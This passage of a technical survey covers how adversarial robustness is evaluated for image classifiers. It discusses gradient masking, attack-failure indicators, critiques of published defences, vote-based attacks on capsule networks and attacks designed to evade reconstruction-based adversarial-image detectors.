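That conclusion is too strong because both measurements describe the slope near one point. At 0.54, the rounding classifier has a predicted slope of zero and a measured slope of zero for any η below 0.01, so it would pass the comparison perfectly. Checking the size of its gradient would reveal the problem. But a network could pass both checks and PGD could still get stuck a few steps later.

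The absence of a warning sign is equally hard to interpret. *Fluently Lying* (2026) tests a spiking object detector and finds that adversarial examples transferred from other models have almost no effect, while white-box attacks have a strong one. It treats this as evidence against gradient masking, which usually makes transfer attacks stronger than white-box attacks. But examples made on an ordinary network may transfer badly to a spiking one for reasons unrelated to masking, in which case even a poor white-box attack would outperform them. The study did not try query-based black-box attacks and leaves the full AutoAttack suite to future work. Its results show that the detector's gradient carries some information, but not that it carries enough for white-box attacks to measure robustness reliably.

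No standard procedure covers all these cases. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes gradient masking as a still-evolving problem and finds no single method that covers both deterministic and random models, let alone multimodal systems and agents.

### Measuring how an attack fails

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2022) automates part of this work. It records what happens during an attack and computes six indicators, each linked to a fix.

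| Indicator | What triggers it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | EoT |
| Silent success | The attack's last image fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss was still improving by 1% or more at the end | More steps or a different step size |
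| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include every component of the real model in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | A different loss |

To measure instability, they draw s = 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the image. If $L_0$ is the loss at the image and $L_i$ is the loss at each nearby point, the indicator is

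$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

Their attacker tries to lower a loss rather than raise one. To check whether an attack has finished, they record the lowest loss found so far, $\hat{L}$, at each of its n steps. They then compute how much of the total improvement came in the last k = 10 steps:

$$D(x) = \frac{\left|\hat{L}^{(n)}-\hat{L}^{(n-k)}\right|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)}-\min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

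If the loss fell from 10 to 2 over the whole attack and by 0.5 in the last ten steps, D is 0.5/8, or about 6%. The attack was still making progress and needs more steps or a different step size.

Pintor and colleagues found a programming error called silent success in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the image from the last step, even if an earlier step had found an adversarial example and the last image was no longer adversarial.

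Pintor and colleagues check the first two indicators on ten random images before running the full attack, because either problem would make it pointless. They then attack all the images, check the next three indicators, apply the fixes, and repeat the attack where necessary. If the attack still fails for no apparent reason, they try an unlimited perturbation budget on ten images.

They applied the procedure to seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on MNIST.

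| Defence | Original evaluation | After fixes | Main problem in the original evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Saturated outputs left no usable gradient |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 9% | Noisy loss, and discarded adversarial examples |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | One random draw per gradient |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Only ten PGD steps |
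| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 1% | Very small gradients, not rescaled |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Attack left out the compression |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Too few steps, and attacks trapped in a "reject" class |

k-Winners-Take-All is close to the designs in this field because its unusual component is inside the network. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input can switch neurons on and off. The model itself isn't random, but EoT still helped. Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the noise. The two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, which did no such averaging, left 35% and 28% accuracy where the repaired attack left 9%. Two indicators still triggered on some images after the repairs, so even 9% may be too high.

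Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because other researchers had already shown the original evaluations to be wrong. The experiment therefore tests whether the indicators detect known mistakes, not how common such mistakes are. An indicator can also trigger when no one has shown that robustness was overestimated. When they ran APGD on six other published models, the unlimited attack failed for each model on at least two of the ten images checked. They call all six evaluations unreliable but didn't produce a stronger attack, so these models may be as robust as reported.

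They also warn that a clean set of indicators does not rule out a better attack. Durgule (2026) gives a related reason for caution in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*. He trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with two strengths of adversarial training. During PGD, the loss curves and the steadiness of the gradient's direction looked similar across models with substantially different robust accuracies. The number of PGD steps before the first mistake separated the models better. The study covers only one small, ordinary network, but it does not support the idea that a smooth attack path means a robust model.

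### A defence that passed several checks

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan, in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported a classifier that rivalled the best adversarially trained models without any adversarial training. It has three parts:

1. The model makes copies of a 32 × 32 image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. It then enlarges the copies to a common size and stacks them into one input.
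2. A simple classifier reads each intermediate layer of the network and makes its own prediction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the final layer left most earlier layers still recognising the original object.
3. A procedure called CrossMax combines the predictions so that no single layer can dominate.

CrossMax takes a table of scores $Z_{n,c}$, where n is the layer and c is the class. It subtracts each layer's highest score, then each class's highest remaining score, and finally takes a middle-ranking value for each class:

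$$A_{n,c} = Z_{n,c}-\max_{c'} Z_{n,c'}, \qquad B_{n,c} = A_{n,c}-\max_{n'} A_{n',c}, \qquad Y_c = \operatorname{median}_n B_{n,c}$$

For layers of one network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan use a high-ranking score, such as the third highest, instead of the median. In an invented example of the median's effect, the attacker has fooled only the third of three layers.

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
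| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Plain average | 3.7 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The plain average gives "car" and CrossMax gives "dog", but CrossMax also changes the gradient. The score for "dog" stays at exactly 0 under small changes, so its gradient is zero. The score for "car" depends only on layer 2, so its gradient carries no information about the other layers. If the attacker pushes layer 2 far enough, a different layer supplies the middle value and the gradient changes abruptly. The random noise and shifts blur the remaining gradient.

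Under AutoAttack-rand at 8/255, the best version trained without adversarial examples scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best dedicated model on CIFAR-100 at the time scored 42.67%.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had further evidence against masking. When they allowed much larger changes, the attacks altered images in ways that people could recognise. At 64/255, AutoAttack turned a bicycle into a snake by reusing parts of the frame as the snake's body. With changes of up to 128/255, gradient steps divided a pear into two apples. The gradient was therefore clearly informative to some extent. They also took a model that had received light adversarial training and replaced the ranking step in CrossMax with a plain average. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they argued that accidental masking would have caused a larger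 drop.

Both arguments have gaps. An attacker with a huge perturbation budget and hundreds of steps can use a gradient that is too noisy to find an adversarial change within 8/255. The version with the plain average kept the random noise and shifts, so the comparison couldn't detect masking caused by them. The AutoAttack-rand figures are also uncertain. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran this attack on only 128 CIFAR-10 images, which gives a margin of error of about eight points. They ran it at the very end and, for fairness, did not tune anything against it, but an adaptive attacker would tune the attack to the model.

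The paper's own table also suggests that the attack did not average over the model's randomness well enough. For a smaller network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacks brought accuracy down to 44.53%, yet the reported robust accuracy was 64.06%. The higher figure appears to come from running the attacked images through the model again. If so, many images that the model misclassified on one random draw were classified correctly on the next.

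*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that the defence was masking its gradients. The researchers examined the loss around test images and traced the masking to the randomness and the method of combining layers. They then attacked with standard adaptive techniques. EoT handles the randomness, and a smooth way of combining the layers can replace CrossMax. Their attack ran PGD in rounds, up to 20 by default, with each round refining the perturbation from the one before.

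The first version of the critique, from November 2024, gave robust accuracies of 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. These figures were too low because of a mistake in the attack, which Fort (2025) documents in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Each round kept its change within 8/255 of the image it started from, but every round after the first started from the previous round's perturbed output, so the changes added up. Fort measured a total change of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Over 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. He found the error while trying to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of the perturbation, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged it in December 2024.

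The corrected version of February 2025 measures every change relative to the original image. Accuracy under attack is then 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, so the mistake had exaggerated the attack's success by 7 and 13 points. Both accuracies are still far below the 72% and 48% in the original paper.

Part of the remaining difference may come from the models. Fort objects that Zhang and colleagues attacked a simplified demonstration version, and he reports more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of its network. He calls that figure preliminary, and it is less than half of the original 48%. He also argues that some successful attacks within 8/255 change what an image shows, because a lecture audience picked the same class as the model for two of them. However, the audience chose from a short list of classes, and two images are too few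 to estimate how often this happens.

The mistake would have been easy to catch by subtracting the original image from the attacked one and checking whether any value had moved by more than ε. This check should use the untouched test image, not a copy that the attack code has modified.

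## Attacking the votes of a capsule network

*Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) reported that a capsule network withstood white-box attacks far better than a convolutional network. Both networks classified smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys in five classes. The attacks were FGSM and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in smaller steps. With ε at 0.2, FGSM pushed the convolutional network's accuracy well below 20%, the rate for random guessing. The capsule network never fell below 20% accuracy, and it also did much better than the convolutional network under BIM.

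Hinton and colleagues don't explain why capsules should resist attack, but their account of how a capsule differs from an ordinary neuron suggests a possible reason. A neuron compares one incoming pattern with its stored weights, while a capsule becomes active when many incoming votes agree. An attacker might therefore have to shift many votes consistently, which sounds harder than shifting one weighted sum.

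Hinton and colleagues checked for gradient masking. The capsule network's gradient contained fewer zeros than the convolutional network's. It was also about 100 times smaller, but that alone would not weaken FGSM and BIM, which use only the sign of each entry. Neither check can show that the gradient points towards an adversarial example, and two other results suggest that it often did not. First, a successful untargeted attack should drive accuracy below the guessing rate, because it pushes the network away from the correct answer, but the capsule network's accuracy never fell that low. Second, when adversarial examples made on one convolutional network were tried on the capsule network and on another convolutional network, the capsule network did not do noticeably better, so its advantage appeared only when the attack used the capsule network's own gradient.

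### Two early challenges

In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Michels and colleagues compared capsule and convolutional networks whose clean accuracy differed by at most 0.25 points on each of four datasets, including Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They measured the average ℓ2 size of the change each attack needed, without setting a perturbation budget, so a larger average means the network was harder to fool.

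| Dataset (convolutional / capsule) | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary | DeepFool | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 | 6.71 / 11.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 2.61 / 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 2.46 / 8.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

The boundary attack is a black-box method that starts with a change large enough to fool the network and gradually shrinks it. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current image, steps towards the nearest wrong class, and repeats. The universal attack uses FGSM steps to build one perturbation for many images. On three of the four datasets, the capsule network was easier to fool with the Carlini–Wagner and boundary attacks and harder to fool with DeepFool. The universal attack needed a larger change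 on the capsule network on all four.

The DeepFool results are suspect. The Carlini–Wagner attack had to make the network give one particular wrong answer, chosen at random, whereas DeepFool could settle for any wrong answer and so should have needed a smaller change. It always did on the convolutional networks, but on the capsule networks it needed a larger change than Carlini–Wagner for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. DeepFool was evidently missing smaller adversarial examples on those three datasets.

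*CapsAttacks* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2019) offers much thinner evidence, from tests on two traffic signs. Its black-box attack uses only the network's output probabilities. It looks for pixels in busy parts of the image, where people are less likely to notice a change, and estimates which alterations would do most to push the network toward a chosen wrong class. It alters 20 values at a time until the total change passes a visibility limit. Within that limit, the attack fooled the capsule network on one sign when aimed at the second-ranked class, but not when aimed at the fifth-ranked class. It did not fool a nine-layer convolutional network on either sign.

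Marchisio and colleagues conclude that the capsule network was slightly less robust than the nine-layer network and more robust than the five-layer one, but two images are too few to support a ranking. The capsule network was also barely confident before the attack. On the first sign, it gave its top answer a probability of 0.037, compared with 0.976 for the nine-layer network, so the attacker had a far smaller gap to close between the top answer and the others.

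### How votes become a classification

Attacking the routing requires knowing what it computes. Gu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that uses the dynamic routing from *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*. The network works as follows.

1. **Primary capsules.** Convolutional layers turn the image into N = 1,024 primary capsules. Each is a vector $u_i$ of eight numbers describing one part of the image.

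2. **Votes.** Each primary capsule i predicts the output of each of the M = 10 class capsules. It does this by multiplying its vector by a learned matrix, and the resulting vote has 16 numbers:
$$\hat u_{j|i} = W_{ij}u_i$$

3. **Coupling weights.** Every primary capsule divides a total weight of 1 among the classes. The scores $b_{ij}$ start at zero, so each class initially gets a tenth:
$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})}$$

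4. **Weighted sum and squashing.** The network adds up the weighted votes for each class. It then shrinks the resulting vector to a length below 1 without changing its direction:
$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\hat u_{j|i}, \qquad v_j = g(s_j) = \frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}$$

5. **Agreement.** The dot product of a vote with the class capsule's current output is large when the two point the same way. The network adds it to the score and returns to step 3:
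$$b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + v_j\cdot\hat u_{j|i}$$

The loop usually runs three times. The length of the final $v_j$ is the network's confidence that class j is present, and the network predicts the class with the longest vector.

An invented example with three primary capsules, two classes and two-dimensional votes shows one update of the weights, which all start at 0.5. The votes for A add up to (4, 0), so $s_A$ is (2, 0), and squashing shortens it to $v_A$ = (0.8, 0). The votes for B add up to (0, 2), so $s_B$ is (0, 1) and $v_B$ is (0, 0.5). The dot product of each vote with the output for its class gives the agreements in the table, and step 3 turns them into new weights.

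| Primary capsule | Vote for A | Vote for B | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | New weight for A | New weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 2) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

With the new weights, $s_A$ is about (2.65, 0.07) and $s_B$ is about (−0.21, 0.92). The length of capsule A grows from 0.80 to 0.88, and that of capsule B shrinks from 0.50 to 0.47. The votes for A all point roughly to the right, while the votes for B point in different directions, so every primary capsule moves weight towards A.

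### Moving the loss to the votes

The obvious way to attack this network is to apply PGD to its output. In what they call the Caps-Attack, Gu and colleagues take the logarithm of each class capsule's length as that class's score, compute the cross-entropy loss, and use its gradient to perturb the image. The gradient has to pass back through every round of routing, in which the weights and outputs depend on each other. The attack left the capsule network with 17.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas the same procedure left a comparable convolutional network with 0%.

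They then looked at what the successful attacks had changed inside the network. On clean images, most votes for the correct class pointed roughly the same way as that class's output capsule. After the attack, most were nearly perpendicular to it and so contributed almost nothing. Votes for the strongest wrong class grew longer and received more weight. The attack worked through the votes, which come one step before the routing and already belong to particular classes.

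Their Vote-Attack therefore leaves the routing out. It takes a plain average of the votes for each class, squashes it, and computes the loss from the result:

$$\bar v_j = g\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat u_{j|i}(x+\delta)\right), \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big((\log\|\bar v_1\|,\ldots,\log\|\bar v_M\|),\,y\big)$$

Any gradient attack, such as PGD, can search for δ. The attacker then runs the resulting image through the complete network, including routing, and counts the attack as a success only if the network misclassifies the image.

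An attack that gives a wrong class the longest average vote usually makes that class win after routing too. In the first round of routing every weight is 1/M, so $s_j$ is the average vote multiplied by N/M. The class with the longest average vote therefore also has the longest capsule after one round, and later rounds tend to reinforce it.

Suppose an attacker of the three-capsule network can move every vote for A one unit to the left and every vote for B one unit up. After the first round, A has a length of 0.20 and B has a length of 0.86. The votes for B now agree with a long capsule and the votes for A with a short one. After one update the lengths are 0.01 and 0.95, so routing has made the network more confident in the wrong answer. This may not happen on every image, because if the average favours the wrong class only narrowly, a tight cluster of votes for the correct class could still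 win in later rounds.

Gu and colleagues also tried two other ways of combining the votes, using the same PGD attack on CIFAR-10. Squashing each vote before averaging reduced accuracy to 4.06%, close to the 4.83% from the main version. Computing a separate loss for each vote and averaging the losses reduced accuracy only to 43.31%, a much weaker attack than going through the routing. They attribute this weakness to a few strong votes dominating the gradient.

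### What the attack achieved

The convolutional baseline was ResNet-18, and the capsule network used the same layers to produce its primary capsules, then applied voting and dynamic routing. Without adversarial training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.18% for ResNet-18 and 92.80% for the capsule network. On SVHN it was 94.46% and 94.16%, respectively. The ℓ∞ budgets were 0.031 on CIFAR-10 (about 8/255) and 0.047 on SVHN (about 12/255). DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner had an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. All scores are averages over five runs.

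| Attack | CIFAR-10: ResNet-18 | Capsule outputs | Capsule votes | SVHN: ResNet-18 | Capsule outputs | Capsule votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.60% | 44.55% | 26.21% | 14.57% | 58.32% | 49.16% |
| BIM | 0.15% | 24.43% | 8.12% | 2.90% | 50.25% | 31.46% |
| PGD | 0% | 17.30% | 4.83% | 0.06% | 34.82% | 8.11% |
| DeepFool | 0.08% | 26.55% | 20.83% | 3.05% | 45.76% | 39.31% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.24% | 18.91% | 6.66% | 2.16% | 44.29% | 27.94% |

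Attacking the votes worked better than attacking the outputs in every row. Under PGD, the capsule network's lead over ResNet-18 shrank from 17 points to about 5 on CIFAR-10 and from about 35 to 8 on SVHN. The perturbations were about the same size for both targets. On CIFAR-10, successful PGD perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 1.12 when they targeted votes and 1.10 when they targeted outputs.

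The lead over ResNet-18 shrinks much less under DeepFool, which leaves the capsule network with 39.31% accuracy on SVHN, compared with 3.05% for ResNet-18. Given DeepFool's record on the capsule networks of Michels and colleagues, the 39.31% may reflect a poor search for adversarial examples. In the targeted test on CIFAR-10, PGD produced the chosen wrong class on 65.94% of images when it attacked the capsule network's outputs and 75.35% when it attacked the votes, compared with 99.97% for ResNet-18.

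Adversarial training removed most of the difference between the two attacks. Gu and colleagues trained both architectures on examples from eight-step PGD and tested them with 40-step PGD. For the capsule network, the training attack targeted the outputs. They also trained a capsule network with a loss that combined the output and vote attacks.

| Dataset | Model and training | Clean accuracy | PGD on outputs | PGD on votes |
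|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial | 79.45% | 43.91% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Capsules, adversarial | 75.00% | 45.49% | 43.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Capsules, adversarial with votes | 76.42% | 49.62% | 44.12% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18, adversarial | 87.90% | 36.05% | – |
| SVHN | Capsules, adversarial | 86.00% | 33.40% | 30.44% |
| SVHN | Capsules, adversarial with votes | 83.89% | 39.13% | 34.92% |

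After ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the capsule network leads ResNet-18 by 1.6 points under an attack on the outputs alone, but the two tie under the vote attack. On SVHN, ResNet-18 is ahead under either attack. These results matter more than those for the undefended models because developers who wanted a robust classifier would use adversarial training, and here the capsules add no measurable robustness to it.

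Adding votes to the training loss raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by about four points under the output attack but by only half a point under the vote attack, which is within the variation between runs. Testing with only the output attack would have made this training method look much better than it was. On SVHN, the gain exceeded the variation between runs under both attacks, but clean accuracy fell by two points. Gu and colleagues advise against training on the vote attack alone, because the network can then adapt its routing to get around perturbations that never had to pass through that routing.

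Skipping the routing also saves time. On one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, making an adversarial example with PGD took 472 milliseconds when attacking the outputs and 415 when attacking the votes, a saving of 12%. The saving was 27% for Carlini–Wagner and 51% for DeepFool. Most of PGD's remaining time goes to the convolutional layers and the voting, which the attack still has to run at every step.

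### Does the routing hide the gradient?

Gu and colleagues suspected that routing obscures the gradient. The improvement from 17.3% to 4.83% fits that suspicion, and so does the transfer of their adversarial examples between networks. Examples made on a ResNet-18 fooled the capsule network 97.53% of the time. If they measured that rate over all test images, the capsule network's robust accuracy is at most about 2.5%. A black-box attack would then have beaten both white-box attacks, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking.

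They attribute the high rate to the ResNet-18 layers that the two networks share. That explains why the examples transfer, but not why an attacker with full access to the capsule network did worse. Shared layers also can't explain why examples from VGG-19, a convolutional network of a different design, fooled the capsule network 80.38% of the time. The Caps-Attack, with full access, did barely better than the VGG-19 examples, leaving the capsule network with 17.3% accuracy.

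These results don't prove that the routing loop is what makes attacks on the output weaker, because the vote attack changes the loss as well as removing the loop. All three ways of combining the votes bypass the routing, yet the network's accuracy under attack ranges from 4.06% to 43.31% depending on which is used. The choice of loss therefore matters at least as much as the bypass, and a better loss at the output might have narrowed the difference between the output and vote attacks.

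The squashing function is another suspect. The slope of the log-length score with respect to the length of the unsquashed vector is

$$\frac{d\log\|v_j\|}{d\|s_j\|} = \frac{2}{\|s_j\|\,(1+\|s_j\|^2)}$$

For a confident class with $\|s_j\|$ = 3, which gives a capsule length of 0.9, the slope is 0.07. For a weak class with $\|s_j\|$ = 0.5, it is 3.2, which is 48 times larger. This imbalance affects PGD even though the gradient's overall size does not, and it masks the effect of weakening the correct class. The vote attack avoids much of this problem because it takes a plain average over 1,024 votes. That average is about 100 times shorter than the first-round sum, so every class stays away from the flat part of the squashing curve.

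Michels and colleagues' results hint at the same thing. Their Carlini–Wagner attack used a transformation that spreads out capsule lengths close to 1. DeepFool used the lengths directly, and it was the one that missed nearby adversarial examples.

Two further attacks would distinguish between the explanations. The first runs the full routing but computes the loss from the unsquashed lengths $\|s_j\|$. If accuracy falls to around 5%, squashing was hiding the gradient. The second, unlike the vote attack, runs the full routing in the forward pass, but it treats the final coupling weights as constants when computing the gradient. This would be a simple form of BPDA, which Gu and colleagues considered, but they judged several rounds of routing hard to approximate.

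Recording how often PGD fools the averaged votes would also help. If it fools them on nearly every image, then the routing recovered the right answer on the 4.83% that survived, and an attack that includes the routing might succeed on those. If not, PGD's search needs improving.

Gu and colleagues decline to call capsule networks more robust, although the capsule network did better than ResNet-18 under most of their attacks. They point out that it has more parameters, since the matrices that produce the votes add about 1.3 million, and they expect stronger attacks to lower its accuracy further. Their caution is justified because they did not run AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, an attack that needs no gradient, and a loss called DLR that is insensitive to the scale of the scores. They also did not combine their own attacks. An image should count as robust only if it survives the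 output attack, the vote attack and the transferred examples, and the share of images that survive all three can't exceed the lowest share that survives any one of them.

Gu later went further in his thesis, writing that dynamic routing can even harm robustness. But his clearest evidence comes from transformed digits, not from attacks.

### Capsule networks with other kinds of routing

The vote attack does not directly test the claim from 2018. Hinton and colleagues used EM routing, in which a class capsule's confidence does not depend on the length of a vector. Each capsule has a 4 × 4 matrix that describes the entity's position and orientation and a separate number, its activation, for the probability that the entity is present. The routing looks for tight clusters of votes. For each higher capsule j, it computes the mean $\mu_j^h$ and spread $\sigma_j^h$ of the votes in each of their 16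 entries h, and then an activation:

$$\text{cost}_j^h = \big(\beta_u + \log\sigma_j^h\big)\sum_i R_{ij}, \qquad a_j = \text{logistic}\Big(\lambda\big(\beta_a - \sum_h \text{cost}_j^h\big)\Big)$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is the amount of lower capsule i currently assigned to j, the two β values are learned, and λ follows a fixed schedule that makes the decision sharper in later rounds. A smaller spread gives a lower cost and therefore a higher activation. The routing then shifts each lower capsule's assignment towards the active clusters that best fit its vote. This process normally repeats three times.

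Averaging the votes would be the wrong attack on this network, because the average gives a cluster's position but not its tightness. Gu and colleagues suggest attacking the activations instead and leave the details to future work. A direct implementation would keep the assignments equal, compute the spread of the votes once, and use the expression inside the logistic function as each class's score, so that the logistic function can't flatten the gradient. The attacker would then spread out the votes for the correct class and bring together the votes for a wrong one. The 2018 network also has three successive routing stages between its four layers of capsules, so the attacker must decide whether to bypass all of them or only the last.

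Other capsule designs also need their own attacks. *An Adversarial Attack against Stacked Capsule Autoencoder* (Dai, 2020) presents one for a network that encodes an image as capsules and passes the result to a separate classifier.

Developers of new capsule networks still rely on general-purpose attacks. *OrthCaps* (2024) removes redundant capsules and claims that this improves robustness. On CIFAR-10, its network was 9% more accurate than the original capsule network under a 40-step PGD attack with a maximum perturbation of 0.1. The attack also needed 1.72 times as many queries, which the paper counts as a sign of robustness, but a masked gradient would slow an attack in the same way.

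Hu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MSPCaps*, replaced the iterative loop altogether. Their network extracts capsules at three resolutions. A group of fine capsules covers the same patch of the image as one coarse capsule k, and the coarse capsule's weight depends on the fine capsule in the group whose vote agrees with it best:

$$c_{jk} = \text{softmax}\left(\max_{m}\frac{\hat u^{(1)}_{j|m,k}\cdot\hat u^{(2)}_{j|k}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

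The superscripts (1) and (2) mark fine and coarse votes, m runs over the fine capsules in the group, and d is the number of entries in a vote. The network adds up the coarse votes with these weights and squashes the sum. It does this twice, first combining the fine and middle resolutions, then the result with the coarsest.

The large version reached 92.88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Hu and colleagues describe its stability under attack as exceptional. They tested it with FGSM and ten-step BIM but present the results only as a graph. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, BIM had not converged after ten steps. BIM on the outputs left their capsule network with 24.43% accuracy, while PGD on the votes left it with 4.83%, so a similar test could greatly overstate the new network's robustness. Accuracy that stays high as ε increases is also a warning sign of masking.

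The graph compares the large version of MSPCaps with the original capsule network and a small version of MSPCaps. The small version's accuracy dropped below the original network's once ε exceeded 0.01. It uses the same kind of routing as the large version, so routing alone can't explain the large version's apparent robustness. Hu and colleagues had already trained a large version with dynamic routing instead of their own, and it reached 92.56% clean accuracy. Attacking both large versions would have isolated the effect of the new routing much better.

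An attack must still be adapted to this design, even without the loop. The maximum passes a gradient to only one fine capsule in each group, and a small change to the image can change which capsule that is. Gu and colleagues' loss would also need changing, because the finer capsules influence the answer only through the weights. An attacker who replaced the weights with a plain average would be attacking only the coarsest capsules. A fuller attack would keep the real weights on the forward pass and replace the maximum with a smooth average on the backward pass, so that every fine capsule contributes to the gradient.

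## Attacking capsule networks that also reject suspicious images

A classifier can defend against attacks by rejecting suspicious images. The original capsule network includes a reconstruction network, which rebuilds the input image and was at first used only to aid training. In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) used this network to detect adversarial images. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) tested the detector more thoroughly and designed a stronger attack on it.

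### Rebuilding the image from the winning capsule

The detector adds three steps to ordinary classification:

1. The network classifies image x as usual, and the class f(x) with the longest capsule wins. The detector sets every other class capsule to zero.
2. The reconstruction network turns the winning capsule $v_{f(x)}$ into an image $r(v_{f(x)})$.
3. The detector measures the ℓ2 distance between the two images and rejects x if the distance is above a threshold θ:

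$$d(x) = \big\|r(v_{f(x)}) - x\big\|_2 > \theta$$

Both groups set θ at the 95th percentile of the distances for clean validation images, so the detector wrongly rejects about 5% of clean images.

Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 4 so slightly that a person sees no difference, and the network classifies it as a 3. The image reconstructed from the capsule for 3 tends to be a 3 or a blur, which looks very different from the 4 in the input. To avoid rejection, the attacker must therefore make the network give a wrong answer while keeping the reconstruction close to the input.

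The method also works on convolutional networks. Qin and colleagues built two for comparison, with as many parameters as the capsule network. One, the class-conditional network, divides its last hidden layer into one group of neurons per class and rebuilds the image from the predicted class's group. The other rebuilds it from the whole layer.

### Counting the mistakes that get through

The success rate S is the share of attacked images that the network misclassifies. The undetected rate R is the share that it misclassifies and the detector also accepts. For N images $x'_i$ with correct labels $y_i$:

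$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x'_i)\neq y_i\big], \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x'_i)\neq y_i \text{ and } d(x'_i)\le\theta\big]$$

For a targeted attack, $f(x'_i)=t_i$ replaces $f(x'_i)\neq y_i$, where $t_i$ is the target class.

An attack that fools the classifier more often can do less damage to a system that also has a detector. For example, one attack on 100 images might fool the classifier on 90, but if the detector rejects 80 of those, only 10 get through. A second attack on the same images might fool the classifier on only 60, but if the detector rejects 6 of those, 54 get through, more than five times as many.

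On MNIST, an untargeted PGD attack that ignored the detector fooled the capsule network on 99% of images, but the detector caught practically all of them. An attack that accounted for the detector fooled the network on only 88.1%, but 37.9% got past the detector.

Earlier work often reported the share of attacked images that the detector caught. Qin and colleagues object that this share includes failed attacks, which a detector doesn't need to catch. The undetected rate should also be reported with the false positive rate, since a detector that rejected every image would have an undetected rate of zero.

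### The reconstructive attack

By 2018, researchers knew that detectors had to be tested with attacks designed to evade them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had examined ten proposed detectors and concluded that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than people had thought. Many of the detectors failed even against an attacker who knew nothing about them.

The reconstructive attack of Qin and colleagues alternates between the two conditions. In each iteration, the attacker first changes the perturbation δ to raise the classification loss L, then changes it again to reduce the reconstruction error:

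$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\Big(\delta + c\,\beta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big)$$

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\Big(\delta - c\,(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \|r(v_{f(x+\delta)})-(x+\delta)\|_2\big)\Big)$$

Here c is the step size, and $\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon$ keeps every change within the budget. The second update uses the class that the network predicts after the first. If the first update causes a misclassification, the network therefore reconstructs the image from a wrong class's capsule.

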